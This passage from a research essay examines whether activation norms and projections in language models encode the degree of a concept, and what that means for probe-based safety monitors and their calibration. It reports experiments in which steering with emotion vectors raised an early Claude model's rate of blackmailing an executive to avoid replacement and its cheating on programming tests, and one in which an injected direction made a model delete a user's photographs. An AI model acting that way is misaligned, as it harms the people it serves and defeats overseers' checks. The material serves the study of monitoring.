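w · (g ⊙ √d h/‖h‖) = √d ‖g ⊙ w‖ cos φ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and φ is the angle between h and the fixed vector g ⊙ w. Everything in front of the cosine is constant, so whatever weights the module has learned, the first thing it computes is a set of rescaled cosines.

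Activations A and B from the previous section have the same projection onto the danger direction, but B's norm is three times A's. If a module in the next layer reads danger along that direction, it receives a signal three times as strong from A as from B, because the model normalises activations before the module reads them. If a monitor is meant to track what the model can use at that point, this is a reason to use the cosine, or better still, to apply the model's own normalisation before the probe.

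The norm comes back in when the module adds its output to the residual stream. If the output has length 5 and is at right angles to the activation, it turns an activation of norm 20 by 14 degrees and one of norm 60 by only 5. A long activation is harder to redirect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The relative size drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. (Some neurons also seem to exploit normalisation to adjust how confident the model's next-token prediction is.)

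The same reasoning explains the experiment with β. If every activation at some layer becomes 1.2 times longer, the later modules at first receive the same normalised inputs and produce the same outputs, but these outputs are now smaller relative to the residual stream. The final prediction is exactly the same as if the activations had kept their length and every later module's output had shrunk by a sixth. So after strong steering, these models predict text better when the last quarter of their layers contributes less. This could be because those layers work badly on activations unlike any that occurred in training.

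Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that an activation with a larger norm has more capacity, which leaves room for other information alongside the steered concept. This is harder to reconcile with normalisation, because multiplying an activation by 1.2 enlarges the concept and everything else equally, and the next module receives only their relative sizes.

### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

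Vardhan and Teja approached the question from the other side, by damaging either the direction or the norm and comparing the harm. A fair comparison needs changes of equal size, so they fixed the distance δ between the original activation and the altered one. For a rescaling, this gives

h′ = (1 ± δ/‖h‖) h

with the plus or minus chosen at random. For a rotation towards a random direction v at right angles to h, it gives

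h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ ĥ + sin θ v), where θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

and ĥ is h divided by its norm. For an activation of norm 20 and δ = 5, the rescaling changes the norm to 15 or 25, and the rotation turns the activation by about 14 degrees.

They applied these changes to every token at each of layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They then measured the loss, which is a measure of error in next-token prediction, and subject–verb agreement. To test agreement, they checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Without the changes, the loss was 4.1 and the grammatical sentence had the higher probability in 89.5% of pairs.

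| δ | Rise in loss, rotation | Rise in loss, rescaling | Fall in agreement accuracy, rotation (points) | Fall in agreement accuracy, rescaling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 1.6 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 | 12.4 | 33.5 |
| 15 | 7.718 | 4.600 | 22.1 | 36.0 |

At δ = 1, rotations raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescalings did. The ratio fell to 1.4 at δ = 20, by which point larger rotations raised the loss little further. Rescalings, however, harmed subject–verb agreement more than rotations did.

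The loss result is expected given normalisation. At δ = 1, a rescaling changes the norm by about 5%. The modules that read the altered activation still receive the same input as before, so the only effect is a slight change in the relative weight of what later modules add. A rotation changes every module's input. Vardhan and Teja found that, at δ = 5, rotations moved the last layer's activations 123.8 units from where they would otherwise have been, while rescalings moved them only 38.9. The ratio of 42.9 therefore largely reflects how the model processes activations, and is little evidence of where any particular concept is stored.

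For a single concept, however, a rotation typically changes the projection less than a rescaling does. Pythia-410M's activations have 1,024 entries, so a random direction has a cosine of about 0.03 with any concept direction. With δ = 1, a rotation typically shifts a projection of 6 by about 0.03, while a rescaling shifts it by 0.3. The rotation does its damage by slightly changing a great many features at once. This may be why a part-of-speech probe on the direction still reached 79.9% after rotations, only 1.7 points lower than before. Random noise in an activation's direction can therefore ruin a model's predictions while barely changing a monitor's score.

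The result on agreement is harder to explain. Vardhan and Teja propose that the norm encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure. They found a correlation of 0.142 between norm and depth, which fell to 0.036 after rescaling. But the original correlation accounts for only 2% of the variation, and random changes to the norm will weaken its correlation with anything. The random choice of plus or minus may also have contributed to the result. If the model's activations became longer for one sentence of a pair and shorter for the other, the test would compare probabilities from a model damaged in two different ways.

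They also tried to trace the damage by saving outputs from an undamaged run and inserting them into the damaged one. Restoring the attention outputs recovered 28.4% of the loss caused by rotations and 15.2% of that caused by rescalings. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs recovered 13.7% and 29.9%. This is consistent with the two kinds of damage acting through partly different parts of the model, but even the more effective repair for each leaves about 70% of the loss unexplained. These results also concern the loss, so they don't explain the reversal on agreement.

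The pattern doesn't hold in every model. At δ = 2, rotations damaged the loss 56.8 times as much as rescalings in the larger Pythia-1.4B, and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm. But in OPT, restoring attention helped more after rescalings than after rotations. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescalings did about five times as much damage as rotations.

Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation is responsible. There are good reasons to doubt this. RMSNorm removes the norm just as LayerNorm does, and the only difference in their geometry is the step that removes the part along the uniform vector. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, two of them with RMSNorm, and found that activations have almost nothing along that vector on average in either kind, so removing it should change little. The results with β point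 the same way. At a target cosine of 0.1, raising the norm by a fifth moved the perplexity multiple only from 1.10 to 1.12 across seven models that all use RMSNorm. (That was a uniform change at one late layer, not random changes at eight middle ones.)

TinyLlama's activations may simply be shorter, in which case the same δ would be a larger change relative to their length. If an activation is shorter than δ, the shrinking formula multiplies it by a negative number, which reverses its direction. With only one RMSNorm model tested, it is hard to tell whether this is the explanation.

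### Features stored by size

A few networks store information in the size of a vector. The clearest case is in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps everything in a single vector. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes recurrent networks trained to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order.

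Networks with vectors of 512 or 1,024 entries stored the symbols at each position in a separate set of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 entries, used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared and marked its position by scale. To produce the sequence, these networks output the symbol with the largest component, subtract that component, and repeat. The paper used 30 symbols in up to ten positions, which would require 300 distinguishable directions if each position had its own set, but only 30 if scale marks position.

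To check this, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one symbol in the stored sequence with another by adding

s(E_new − E_old)

to the vector, where each E is a learned vector for a symbol and s is a scale that depends on the position. In networks with 64 entries, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. Methods that assumed separate directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, managed at most 1%.

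This result disproves the strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode everything as directions. It is unclear how far the result applies to language models, because the scheme only suits information that a network reads back in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers, the design behind current language models. However, they point out that language models also have to fit a very large number of features into relatively small vectors.

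An example closer to monitoring is a small text classifier built as a puzzle for people learning about AI safety. It decides whether a short text has each of eight features, such as mentioning food or a country. In one layer, linear probes detect seven of the features almost perfectly. For the eighth, mentioning a country, a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, but a small nonlinear probe reaches 0.99.

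The network stores "country" along the same direction as "food". The projection is positive when the text mentions food and negative when it doesn't. It is close to zero, on either side, when the text mentions a country. The square of the projection alone detects countries with an AUROC of 0.98. The two features are statistically independent in the data, so the network isn't exploiting a link between them. A food monitor that treated a larger projection as more food would be measuring the absence of a country.

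The norm of the whole activation also detects countries in this network, with an AUROC of 0.79 when a shorter activation is treated as evidence that a country is mentioned. This is presumably because a small projection makes the whole vector slightly shorter. So even when the norm carries a signal, it may only reflect information stored along one direction.

### Why a null result for the norm leaves degree open

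It would be easy to read the probing results as showing that only direction matters and size does not. But the norm in those experiments was the length of the whole activation, and a projection can vary a great deal without changing it noticeably. Suppose a mild insult has a projection of 2 onto a toxicity direction, a vicious one has a projection of 5, and everything else in both activations has length 20:

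| | Projection | Norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | 2 | 20.1 | 0.10 |
| Vicious insult | 5 | 20.6 | 0.24 |

The projection is two and a half times as large for the vicious insult as for the milder one, but the norm is less than 3% larger. Norms at the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary by 8% anyway, so a probe that used only the norm would do little better than guessing the severity, even though the projection tracks it perfectly.

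The cosine rises almost as steeply as the projection, so normalisation would preserve degree. Calling a concept "angular" doesn't specify whether the angle marks only its presence or also its degree. It also doesn't rule out that the projection's size reflects something else, as it does in the food and country classifier.

The probes' yes-or-no labels also can't show whether distance along a direction tracks the degree of a concept, because they don't record degree. The steering experiments have a similar limitation, since a metric that counts positive continuations doesn't record how positive each one is. Researchers need examples graded by degree to test this.

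## Whether a larger projection means a more intense concept

A few studies have examples graded by intensity. In the most relevant one, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found directions for 171 emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked how the readings changed as a situation got worse.

To find the directions, they had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Some of what remained was unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text. This is a form of difference-in-means with the other emotions in place of the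 harmless examples. The labels record which emotion a story is about, but not how strongly the character feels it.

### Prompts that differ only in a number

Sofroniew and colleagues then wrote prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied X from safe to dangerous doses of Tylenol (paracetamol). They took the readings at the last token before the model's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell as the claimed dose approached life-threatening levels.

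The wording hardly changes, so the readings can't be a response to frightening words. A second experiment makes it unlikely that they simply follow large digits. The user feels great, has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and wants more. In early layers, the readings at the digit did not differ systematically between the two doses. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was widest just before the reply. Since the user is cheerful, the reading seems to reflect the model's assessment of the situation rather than the user's mood.

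This is good evidence for the intensity reading, because the stories gave the direction no information about degree and the projection still moved with it. (The paper reports some of its readings as cosines and others as projections. At the same token of nearly identical prompts, the norm probably barely changes, so the choice should matter little here.)

Intensity may also affect an activation's direction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the first main axis along which their emotion vectors differ matches human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.81. The second matches ratings of arousal, or how worked up the emotion makes a person, with a correlation of 0.66. "Outraged" is near one end of this second axis and "nostalgic" is near the other. So when a model goes from representing nervousness to representing terror, its activation may change direction as well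 as move further along the original one.

The arousal axis is less reliable than the pleasantness axis. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis in two small open models, using stories from each. The pleasantness axis reappeared, with correlations of up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. The correlation for arousal reached 0.45 with one set of stories, but with the other set it never exceeded 0.21 in either model. Different training texts may therefore produce quite different directions for intensity.

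### Ranking words and quantities

Older evidence comes from adjectives that describe the same property to different degrees, such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous". Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, studied them in BERT, an early and much smaller language model. They placed each adjective of a scale in the same ten sentences, subtracted the vector for the mildest from the vector for the most extreme, and averaged the differences over many scales. They then ranked adjectives from a different dataset by their cosine with the resulting direction. These are their best results for the share of pairs ranked correctly, next to a baseline that assumes rarer words are more intense:

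| Dataset | Intensity direction | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| DeMelo | 65% | 58% |
| Crowd | 74% | 61% |
| Wilkinson | 93% | 75% |

The direction beats the baseline on all three datasets, although frequency may explain some of its success. A direction from a single pair of words, "awesome" minus "good", worked almost as well on the first two. Using the dot product, which ranks words by projection, gave very similar results.

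The method doesn't provide a direction for presence, which a monitor needs. Subtracting "pretty" from "gorgeous" cancels most of what the two words share, including beauty, and leaves the difference in degree. A harm probe instead comes from subtracting harmless examples from harmful ones. The adjective results therefore show that BERT's vectors contain information about degree, but they don't show that degree lies along the direction a yes-or-no probe would find.

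A general direction for intensity might not separate intensity from confidence either. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024), which uses the same cosine method, gives the example of "likely" and "certain", which belong to a scale of likelihood. A direction that ranks "terrifying" above "scary" should also rank "certain" above "likely", and a more intense word on that scale expresses more confidence.

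Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives a theoretical reason to expect projections to follow rank. Singh trained small one-layer models only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden ordering of 10 to 20 items, then tested them on items further apart. When the models succeeded, the items' vectors lay roughly along a line in the correct order. With 15 items, the correlation between position and rank was 0.96.

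The explanation is simple. Suppose the model compares items by their projections s onto one fixed direction, and training requires each item to score at least γ above the one before it. Training also penalises long vectors. Any part of a vector at right angles to the direction adds length without helping the comparison, and so does any gap wider than γ. The shortest vectors that satisfy the requirement therefore lie on a line with equal gaps, centred on zero:

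sᵢ = γ (i − (N − 1)/2)

where N is the number of items and i runs from 0 to N − 1. With five items and γ = 1, the projections are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. (In the trained models, the items at the two ends sat further out than this.) Here the projection gives the rank exactly, but the norm doesn't, because the lowest and highest items have equally long vectors.

The models' confidence in their answers also grew with the distance between two items. This follows from Singh's account, in which the answer depends on the difference between the two items' projections. That difference is 4 for the first and last of the five items and 1 for neighbours. A monitor's threshold acts much like a fixed item on the line. If the concept is danger, a more serious case lies further above the threshold and is also more certain to count as danger, so one projection could legitimately indicate both.

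Singh found a looser version of this geometry in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best correlation with rank was about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. The lower figure for months is unsurprising because they form a cycle, with December next to January. The directions for digits, months and words for size were nearly at right angles. That seems to conflict with the adjective study, in which one direction worked for many scales. But each of Singh's directions came from only about a dozen items, so noise could easily hide a shared component. Until someone settles this, it would be unwise to assume that a direction that ranks threats of violence by severity also ranks frauds.

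### Asking the model for a rating

Researchers can also get graded labels by asking the model itself. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each hold 100 ten-turn conversations. They ran probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity throughout. After each reply, they asked the model for a rating, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so it could not affect later turns. If a larger projection corresponds to a happier state and the ratings are accurate, the projection and the rating should rise and fall together.

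The probe scores mostly did not track the model's ratings. When the probe score for a reply was one standard deviation higher, the rating that followed was higher by only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations on average, depending on the concept. Over the ten turns, the scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. The link was stronger, at 0.09 to 0.33, for probe scores taken at the token where the model begins its answer to the rating question. But by then the question had shifted the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. A rating was more closely related to the probe for the same concept than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

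The problem may be the ratings rather than the probes. When Martorell and Bianchi told the models to respond in, for example, the happiest way possible, the probes' scores were far higher than under the opposite instruction. But this compares only the two extremes, so the probes could pass the test without tracking anything in between. The result is weak evidence against the intensity reading and stronger evidence against using a model's own ratings to check it.

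### Steering by different amounts

If a model uses a projection as a measure of degree, larger changes to it should have larger effects. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in a scenario where the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released one recognises the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. They added or subtracted emotion vectors, with the strength expressed as a fraction of the average activation norm. These are the blackmail rates:

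| Strength | "Desperate" vector | "Calm" vector |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 66% |
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| +0.05 | 72% | 0% |

This effect is large for such a small change to the activation. Steering at a strength of 0.05 rotates an activation of average norm by at most about 3 degrees. On programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector at a strength of −0.1 and about 70% of the time at +0.1.

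The experiments show that these directions affect behaviour, but a blackmail rate measures how often the model blackmails, not how intense the represented desperation is. Stronger steering might make the model represent greater desperation, or make it more likely to represent its character as desperate at all. Either would raise the rate. The text of the replies is more informative. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "calm" vector during the programming tasks, signs of agitation such as outbursts in capital letters increased with steering strength. This looks like a change in intensity, since steering that affected only presence should make more replies agitated without increasing the agitation in each. However, adding the "desperate" vector sometimes increased cheating without any visible emotion.

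The effect of steering isn't proportional to its strength, and it can't be when the effect is a rate, because a rate can't go below zero or above 100%. Adding the "desperate" vector at 0.05 raised blackmail by 50 percentage points, but subtracting it could lower the rate by at most 22 points, to zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent, from a simplified model. The curve is nearly straight around zero, where doubling the input from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the output from 0.24 to 0.46, but it flattens further out, where doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.76 to 0.96. In the paper's experiments on how often a steered concept appears in the text, the prediction held more often than not. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, which is the more relevant concept for safety monitors.

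Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fitted S-shaped curves to the effects of steering six models, both in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect reached half its maximum at a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent. Qwen2.5-7B instead needed more strength in chat (33.0) than as an agent (20.6). The same steering strength can therefore have quite different effects in the two settings, and how they compare depends on the strength. For one behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength but smaller than in chat at another.

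Very strong steering can reverse the effect. In one of Pinto's cases, the steered behaviour appeared almost every time at a strength of 30 but had vanished by 43, because the model no longer wrote coherent text. When the model was steered towards anger in the blackmail scenario, the blackmail rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined for a different reason. By 0.1, the model's response was so angry that it told the whole company about the affair, which left nothing to threaten with. The text kept getting angrier while blackmail became rarer, so a decline in the measured behaviour doesn't show that the concept has weakened.

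For some concepts, adding the vector barely changes the text. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, made vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, in much the same way as the emotion vectors. In a model with 32 billion parameters, adding the vector for a broader concept to a text about a narrower one raised the reading only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55, and above that the text became incoherent. Even within this range, the text changed very little, and the concept's name almost never appeared on unrelated prompts.

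Gangloff had expected something like this, because an emotion can always be more intense, while mathematical concepts are rigid, in that something either is a group or isn't. The result fits Beckmann and Queloz's proposal that the meaning of a projection's size depends on the kind of concept. But the vectors for mathematical concepts, unlike those for emotions, are also almost at right angles to the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name, so the weak effects may only show that these vectors work poorly for steering. Braun found a related pattern across 36 behaviours in Llama 2, where steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart along the steering direction, relative to their spread.

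### Whether models can tell how strong a push is

A model might have direct access to the strength of a concept in its activations. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a concept vector to two sentences at different strengths and asking the model which had the stronger "injected thought". With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, it chose correctly 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was less accurate when the strengths were closer. At layers 15 to 30, it did no better than guessing.

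This comparison is more trustworthy than asking the model whether it notices an injection at all. Hahami and colleagues showed that the model's apparent accuracy on that question, 97% in the best case, arose because the injection made it more inclined to answer "yes". The injection raised the chance of "yes" just as much when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

They attribute the failure at later layers partly to how little processing remains after the injection. The injection's size relative to the activation may also matter. They used the same strengths at every layer, but activation vectors get longer with depth, so an injection of strength 7 is relatively much larger at layer 3 than at layer 20.

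In either case, the model may be responding to the size of the disturbance rather than the amount of the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. Some features shortly after the injection respond more strongly to larger disturbances, and together they cover many different directions. Largely separate parts of the model, in later layers, identify the concept. For 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both a push from the first concept towards the second and the opposite push. If it were measuring the amount of one concept, opposite pushes should not both register as an increase.

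A push can also affect what a model does without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) finds that language models do not report injected pain states. But in one of the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-32B had two options, one of which deleted the user's photographs. The model deleted them in 83% of trials when a pain direction was injected, compared with 16% for a sadness direction.

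### Why a large push does not explain a natural reading

Steering can produce a smooth curve even for a concept whose natural values carry no information about degree. Suppose the projection is 6 whenever a message describes a danger, however grave, and 0 otherwise. A later module multiplies the projection by 0.5 and uses the result to make a refusal more likely. Steering the projection from 6 to 12 doubles the module's output and increases refusals, and steering it to 9 has an intermediate effect. An experimenter would see a dose-response curve, even though no real message has a projection of 9 or 12. The curve shows how the later module responds to the projection, but a monitor's operator needs to know what causes the projection to vary.

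The angle-matched steering in the previous section has the same limitation. It shows what happens when an activation reaches a given cosine, but not which texts would produce that cosine.

Gangloff's experiments include a rare direct comparison between natural and artificial changes. Adding one sentence about a mathematical concept to a text, without naming the concept, raised the reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and another language model used as a judge rated the text as more about the concept. Steering at a strength of 0.55 raised the reading of the model's output by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected no difference. So two texts can have similar readings when only one contains more of the concept.

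Steering also differs from natural activity in where it acts. Experimenters usually apply a constant push at every token, whereas the natural "desperate" reading in the blackmail transcripts varied from phrase to phrase. It was high where the model worked out that it had seven minutes left, and dropped when the model went back to routine emails. The constant push could work by raising the reading at tokens where it would normally be low. If so, its effect would be little evidence of how a very high peak differs from a high one.

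Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence linking larger projections to more intense concepts. They wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times without steering. Versions with higher "desperate" readings before the reply tended to produce more blackmail. This is the right kind of comparison, but six prompts are very few, and the versions could easily differ in other ways that encourage blackmail.

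A stronger test would use only projection values that occur naturally. An experimenter could take the activation from a message about a mild danger, replace its projection with the one from a message about a severe danger, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the reply treats the danger as more serious. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a similar swap to study a different question. It divides concept vectors into those Gemma3-27B usually noticed and those it usually missed, and finds the direction that best distinguishes the two groups. Giving the usually noticed vectors the projections of the missed ones along that direction lowered their detection rate from 66% to 39%. Swapping everything except that projection lowered it to 44%. If severity behaves similarly, a single projection will account for only part of it.

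### Separating severity from certainty

The dose prompts avoid the problem of artificial pushes but have their own confound. A higher dose of paracetamol makes harm both more severe and more certain. A rising "afraid" reading could reflect either of these changes, or danger dominating the model's processing more as the dose grows.

This confound may not matter much for fear itself, because people are more afraid both when an outcome is worse and when it is more certain. The result therefore supports the claim that the projection tracks how much fear the situation calls for. It doesn't show that the projection tracks the severity of the danger, which an operator would want to know when deciding how to respond. Labels can have the same confound. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), for example, uses harm grades that combine severity with likelihood.

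To separate the two, an experimenter would have to vary them independently. The simplest design has four groups of messages, with harm that is either certain or uncertain and either mild or severe. One template could produce all four by changing only two numbers: "I swallowed one of ten identical capsules. {N} of them cause vomiting for {X} hours, and the rest are harmless." If N is 10 the harm is certain, and if N is 1 it has a probability of 10%. X can be 5 or 50. Each way of reading the projection then predicts a different pattern:

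| Message | N | X | If it tracks severity | If it tracks certainty | If it tracks expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, mild | 10 | 5 | Low | High | Middle (5 hours) |
| Uncertain, mild | 1 | 5 | Low | Low | Lowest (0.5 hours) |
| Certain, severe | 10 | 50 | High | High | Highest (50 hours) |
| Uncertain, severe | 1 | 50 | High | Low | Middle (5 hours) |

The most useful comparison is between certain, mild harm and uncertain, severe harm. A projection that tracks severity will be higher for the severe harm, while one that tracks certainty will be higher for the mild harm. If the projection tracks expected harm (severity multiplied by probability), it will be about equal for both. The dose prompts can't distinguish these possibilities because severity and certainty increase together in them.

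A projection could also respond to both factors without multiplying them. An experimenter could look for multiplication by checking whether the extra 45 hours raise the projection more when the harm is certain. If the projection levels off at high values, this check would miss the effect. Using four or five values of each factor instead of two would help to detect levelling off.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) varies the severity of harm over four levels to see how models behave, but acknowledges that its levels also change the type of harm and add legal and reputational risks. Varying only the duration of one symptom avoids this problem, but tests a narrow kind of severity. The experimenter should also ask the model how likely the harm is and how long it would last, because a flat response to N would mean little if the model's probability estimate were wrong.

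No published study seems to apply this design to a model's activations, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest precedent is in linguistics, where grammatical sentences tend to be more probable. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) separates the two by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then testing them on new sentences. After this training, a probe that had learned probability instead of grammaticality should identify grammatical sentences no better than chance. The same approach would work for danger, by training a severity probe on messages where the graver harms are less certain.

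## Whether a larger score means greater confidence

If a projection tracks certainty instead of severity, it still matters what the certainty is about. Suppose a shop's assistant has a specification listing a watch as not waterproof, but tells a customer that the watch is "fully waterproof" while a monitor checks for deception. This involves three different probabilities:

| Kind of confidence | What the probability is about | Possible value |
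|---|---|---|
| The monitor's | The reply is deceptive | 70% |
| The model's, in a claim | The watch is waterproof | 2% |
| The model's, in the next token | "Waterproof" comes after "fully" | 99% |

A model can assign a high probability to its next word even when its internal state represents the claim it is making as false. Whether that state represents the claim as true or false, the monitor's classification of the reply can be uncertain. A probe trained on deceptive and honest replies estimates only the probability that a reply is deceptive.

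### Turning a projection into a probability

Suppose the projections of cases with the concept follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m, and those of cases without it follow one with mean −m. Both have variance v. The height of the first curve at a projection s is proportional to exp(−(s − m)²/2v), and the second has s + m in place of s − m. The logarithm of their ratio is

[(s + m)² − (s − m)²] / 2v = 2ms/v

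By Bayes' theorem, adding the logarithm of the prior odds gives the log-odds that the concept is present:

log-odds = 2ms/v + ln(π / (1 − π))

where π is the share of all cases that have the concept. This is a straight line in s, which is exactly what logistic regression fits. The slope is 2m/v, and the prior odds go into the offset. With m = v = 1, the probabilities are:

| Projection | Half of cases positive | 1 in 100 positive | 1 in 1,000 positive |
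|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 36% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 80% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 97% | 75% |

A projection of 2 multiplies the odds by 55 in every column, but the resulting probability ranges from 98% to 5%. A probe trained on equal numbers of both classes will output 98% even if only one real message in a thousand is positive. Lowering the offset by 6.9 would fix this, but the builder would need to know how rare the positive cases are.

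The Gaussian assumption seems reasonable for real probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) found that projections within each class were largely Gaussian. It also uses the standard result that, for Gaussian projections, AUROC depends only on the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. That distance is 2 in all three columns of this example, so the AUROC is 0.92 in each, and a monitor's AUROC can't be used to tell which column applies.

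The assumption of equal variances matters more. If the harmless cases have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the probability that the concept is present, given even prior odds, peaks at 80% for a projection of about 1.7, then falls to 34% at a projection of 4. Beyond the peak, a larger projection makes the concept less likely, because the wider harmless distribution produces more extreme values. A linear probe can't represent this reversal, so its reported probability would keep rising. A monitor for rare events depends on these extremes, where there are few examples to test either assumption.

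### Strong evidence of a mild harm

The score of a probe trained on yes-or-no labels measures how strong the evidence for the label is, because nothing in the derivation refers to degree. Suppose insults appear in 9% of harmful training messages and 0.1% of harmless ones. Questions about toxic gases appear in 9% of harmful messages and 3% of harmless ones, because chemistry students ask them too. On its own, an insult multiplies the odds of harm by 90, and a question about toxic gases multiplies them by 3. A probe that learns this will score a crude insult above a request for help with a gas attack. This is correct for its training task, since the insult is more likely to deserve the label.

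The score follows intensity only where more intense cases are easier to classify. This may well be common, because a vicious comment usually contains more insulting words than a mildly rude one, and a larger overdose leaves less doubt about the danger. But people who intend serious harm have a reason to phrase their requests innocently, so the link between intensity and score may be weakest in the cases that matter most.

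### A monitor for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a monitor to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, which is clearly a matter of degree. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training messages and rate, from 1 to 10, both the stakes of each message and its confidence in that rating. They discarded messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or low confidence, labelled the rest "high" or "low", and trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They used the separate ratings for intensity and confidence only to select and label examples.

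They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records and social media posts about mental health. They filtered these in the same way and balanced them between high- and low-stakes examples. The probes' average AUROC was about 0.92, compared with more than 0.99 on new messages of the kind GPT-4o had written for training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model monitor detected 55%.

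The calibration test compared the probes' probabilities with GPT-4o's average stakes ratings, separately for each dataset. Most curves lay above the line for perfect calibration, which means the probes underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o. Calibration was worst for the mental health posts and for a set of doctor-patient conversations. The doctor-patient set has only 86 test examples, so its curve is noisy. The mental health result is more worrying, because the probes also ranked those posts worse than almost all the language model monitors did.

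This test compares a probability with an average intensity. An average rating of 5.5 could come from a group of moderately risky conversations or from an even mix of trivial and grave ones. The filter removed the moderately risky conversations, so here the average must come from a mix, and the curves mostly show how often the "high" label applies. They can't show whether a moderately risky conversation would get a middling score. A direct test would also need better ratings, because the human annotators' ratings differed from GPT-4o's by 1.6 points on average and from each other's by 1.7.

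The finding that probes underestimate stakes also depends on the balanced test sets. Suppose that 60% of the test conversations to which a probe assigns a 50% probability of being high-stakes are in fact high-stakes. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, as could easily be true of ordinary traffic, that share would fall to 1.5%, and the same probe would greatly overestimate the stakes.

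Some of the probe's mistakes fit the reading that its score measures evidence. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". That word was one of the best predictors of the "high" label in the training data. Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes messages.

### When the data change

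A probe can keep ranking messages correctly on new data while its probabilities become wrong. In the example with m = v = 1, suppose a new kind of text raises every projection by 1, whether or not the concept is present. The two groups are as far apart as before, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But at even prior odds, a projection of 1 now means a 50% probability that the concept is present, while the probe still outputs 88%.

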